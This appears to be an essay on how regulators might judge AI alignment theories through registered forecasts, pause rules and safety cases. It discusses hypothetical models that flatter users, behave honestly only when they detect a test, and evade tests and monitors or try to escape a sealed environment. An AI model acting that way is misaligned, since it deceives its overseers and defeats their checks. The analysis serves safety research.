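Suppose developers train 20 small AI advisers in turn, and before each run two teams forecast whether the new adviser will flatter users more than the one before. Flattery has been rising, and it rises again in 16 of the runs. In the other four it falls because the developers changed how the grader scores compliments.

The first team extends the trend and gives a 90% chance of a rise every time. The second has a theory of how graders affect flattery. It gives a 90% chance of a rise in 16 runs and a 90% chance of a fall in four, and three of those four falls happen. Their Brier scores are:

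| Runs | Trend line | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 where flattery rose | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| The 4 where flattery fell | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| All 20 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The trend line predicts ordinary runs better than the theory does. A regulator who saw only ordinary runs would license the wrong team, so the test needs enough surprising runs to show where the theory predicts better.

Luck could also explain the result. Someone who picked four of the 20 runs at random and predicted falls in them would get at least three right about once in 75 attempts. If 50 teams guessed this way, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them did this well. The regulator should therefore ask the winning team to repeat its success on new runs before relying on its theory.

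Even a team that keeps succeeding may be wrong about more capable models. Imagine a rival theory that makes exactly the same forecasts as the winner for every model that can't reliably tell a test from real use. For models that can, it predicts honest advice in tests and flattery everywhere else. If the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival theory is true, and the record of correct forecasts has the same probability L under both theories, then Bayes' rule gives

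0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.9 × L) = 0.1

Twenty correct forecasts leave the chance at 10%, and so would two thousand, as long as they all concern models below that level.

Forecasts that have held through earlier increases in capability are more relevant, and Chen and colleagues have some encouraging evidence of this kind. Given one case where misconduct increased and one where it didn't, their method rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. It did equally well when tested on the strongest models and on a random selection. But the test models, which include GPT-4.1, are far behind today's frontier. The researchers also chose a simple formula because more flexible ones fitted the weaker models too closely and did worse on stronger ones.

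There will never be many large jumps in capability to learn from. A rough rule from Laplace puts the chance of another success after s successes in a row at (s + 1)/(s + 2). Correct forecasts for three jumps would give 80%, and it would take 98 to reach 99%. A track record alone can't give people the confidence they would want before a dangerous step. They would also need a reason to think that the theory applies to the next model. Fermi's group had that kind of reason from its measurements of delayed neutrons.

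### Could regulators recognise a real solution?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares doubts that regulators could tell real solutions from false ones without a mature science. One company would point out that its model rarely says bad words, another would report that its model can't yet deceive people, and a third would promise to have AIs solve alignment. Perhaps nobody would argue for the more accurate answer, that no one knows what is going on inside the models. The people who want to go ahead have money, power and status, and officials would find it hard to keep refusing them without being able to say what was missing.

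Registered forecasts would help with much of this, because an official doesn't have to understand a theory to check whether its forecasts came true. A company that cites how rarely its model swears would have to say what that implies about the next model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, and its forecasts might do no better than the baseline. If no team could beat the baseline, officials would have a good reason to refuse a licence, and they could point to the results if anyone complained.

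But officials would still need scientific judgement to choose the questions, for example to decide whether flattery about business plans is a good guide to how a model would use real power. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to meet a formal condition whatever its purpose, and other people to try to keep the limits even after AI has become safe. Companies could lobby for easy questions and their opponents for impossible ones. If a model concealed its motives in tests, the neutral body might record a failed forecast as correct.

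Finke also considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the limits. Governments might reject the estimate because they were more or less cautious than the council or weighed unemployment against rogue AI differently. A council could more easily give an acceptable answer to a narrower question, such as whether a theory's record covers the proposed run. Registered forecasts only partly solve Soares's problem, because officials could use them to reject many false solutions but not, on their own, to certify a true one.

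### Too strict or too lax

If the standard is too lax, a regulator could license a run based on a theory that fails for the new model, and people might not be able to undo the result. If it is too strict, the pause could last indefinitely. People would lose the benefits of better AI, and careful developers would keep waiting while others worked in secret or in countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, which would weaken a long pause. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and their treaty would let anyone do a run of that size without approval. They therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms. They acknowledge that world leaders may eventually have to weigh the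 risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two risks compare. Suppose that resuming now carries a 4% chance of an irreversible disaster, and that another year of research would reduce this to 3%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year that the pause collapses, and that the race that followed would end in disaster 20% of the time. The risk from waiting a year is then

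0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 3% = 4.7%

so resuming now would be slightly safer. If the chance of collapse were 5%, the risk from waiting would be about 3.9%, and it would be slightly safer to wait. But early in a pause, when a year of research might reduce the risk from 20% to 15%, waiting would be clearly better even with a 10% chance of collapse.

This suggests a strict standard at first, which regulators might relax once further research was making little difference. But anyone could then get the standard lowered by threatening to break the agreement. People would also disagree about every number in the calculation. And a pause need not always push work towards reckless developers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, argues that when one company stops, others can stop more easily too.

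Whether training resumes would also depend on the rules for a deadlock. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the US and China could each veto a higher limit on training, so the halt would continue until both were satisfied. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke wants the countries to consent to these conditions so that they are neither too lax nor too strict. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If they couldn't agree on an extension either, the limits would lapse whether or not anyone had a theory.

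### Safety cases that combine theory and tests

Regulators could require a safety case in which a partial theory supports some steps and tests or monitoring support the rest, so that they would not have to accept or reject the theory as a whole. The AI Futures Project includes requiring safety cases among its options for slowing AI development. This option most interests Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, although it would be harder to implement than some of the others.

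Suppose a developer wants to train a larger adviser and study it in a sealed environment. Its safety case might have these steps:

1. The training plan is unlikely to make the adviser a strong reward-seeker. The evidence is a registered forecast from a theory that has worked on similar plans, with a stated margin of error.
2. The run is going as the theory predicted. The developer measures reward-seeking at regular checkpoints and stops if the result falls outside the margin.
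3. The adviser can't escape from the sealed environment. The developer tests its hacking ability and has outsiders attack the environment.
4. If the adviser tries to escape, someone will notice in time to stop it. The developer checks this by staging escape attempts and counting how many the monitors catch.

In this case the theory only has to forecast one of the adviser's dispositions well enough to justify starting the run, and to give the developer a value to compare with each measurement. Fermi's group used theory in much the same way when it built the pile layer by layer. The developer would need a stronger case before releasing the adviser, because users would put the adviser in untested situations.

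The difficulty lies in combining the steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the adviser has a dangerous goal. If tests would miss such a goal 20% of the time and the monitors would then fail 5% of the time, the chance that all three go wrong is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.1%

But those failure rates probably come from trials with models that weren't trying to hide anything. A scheming adviser would be more likely to pass the tests and to evade the monitors. If the two rates rise to 80% and 50%, the chance becomes 4%, forty times as high.

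Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards could therefore badly mislead a developer. The theory matters most for judging whether a training plan is likely to produce a model that deceives the people checking it, because tests are weakest there. A partial theory that could reliably forecast such deception would strengthen a safety case more than one that accurately forecast fifty milder faults.
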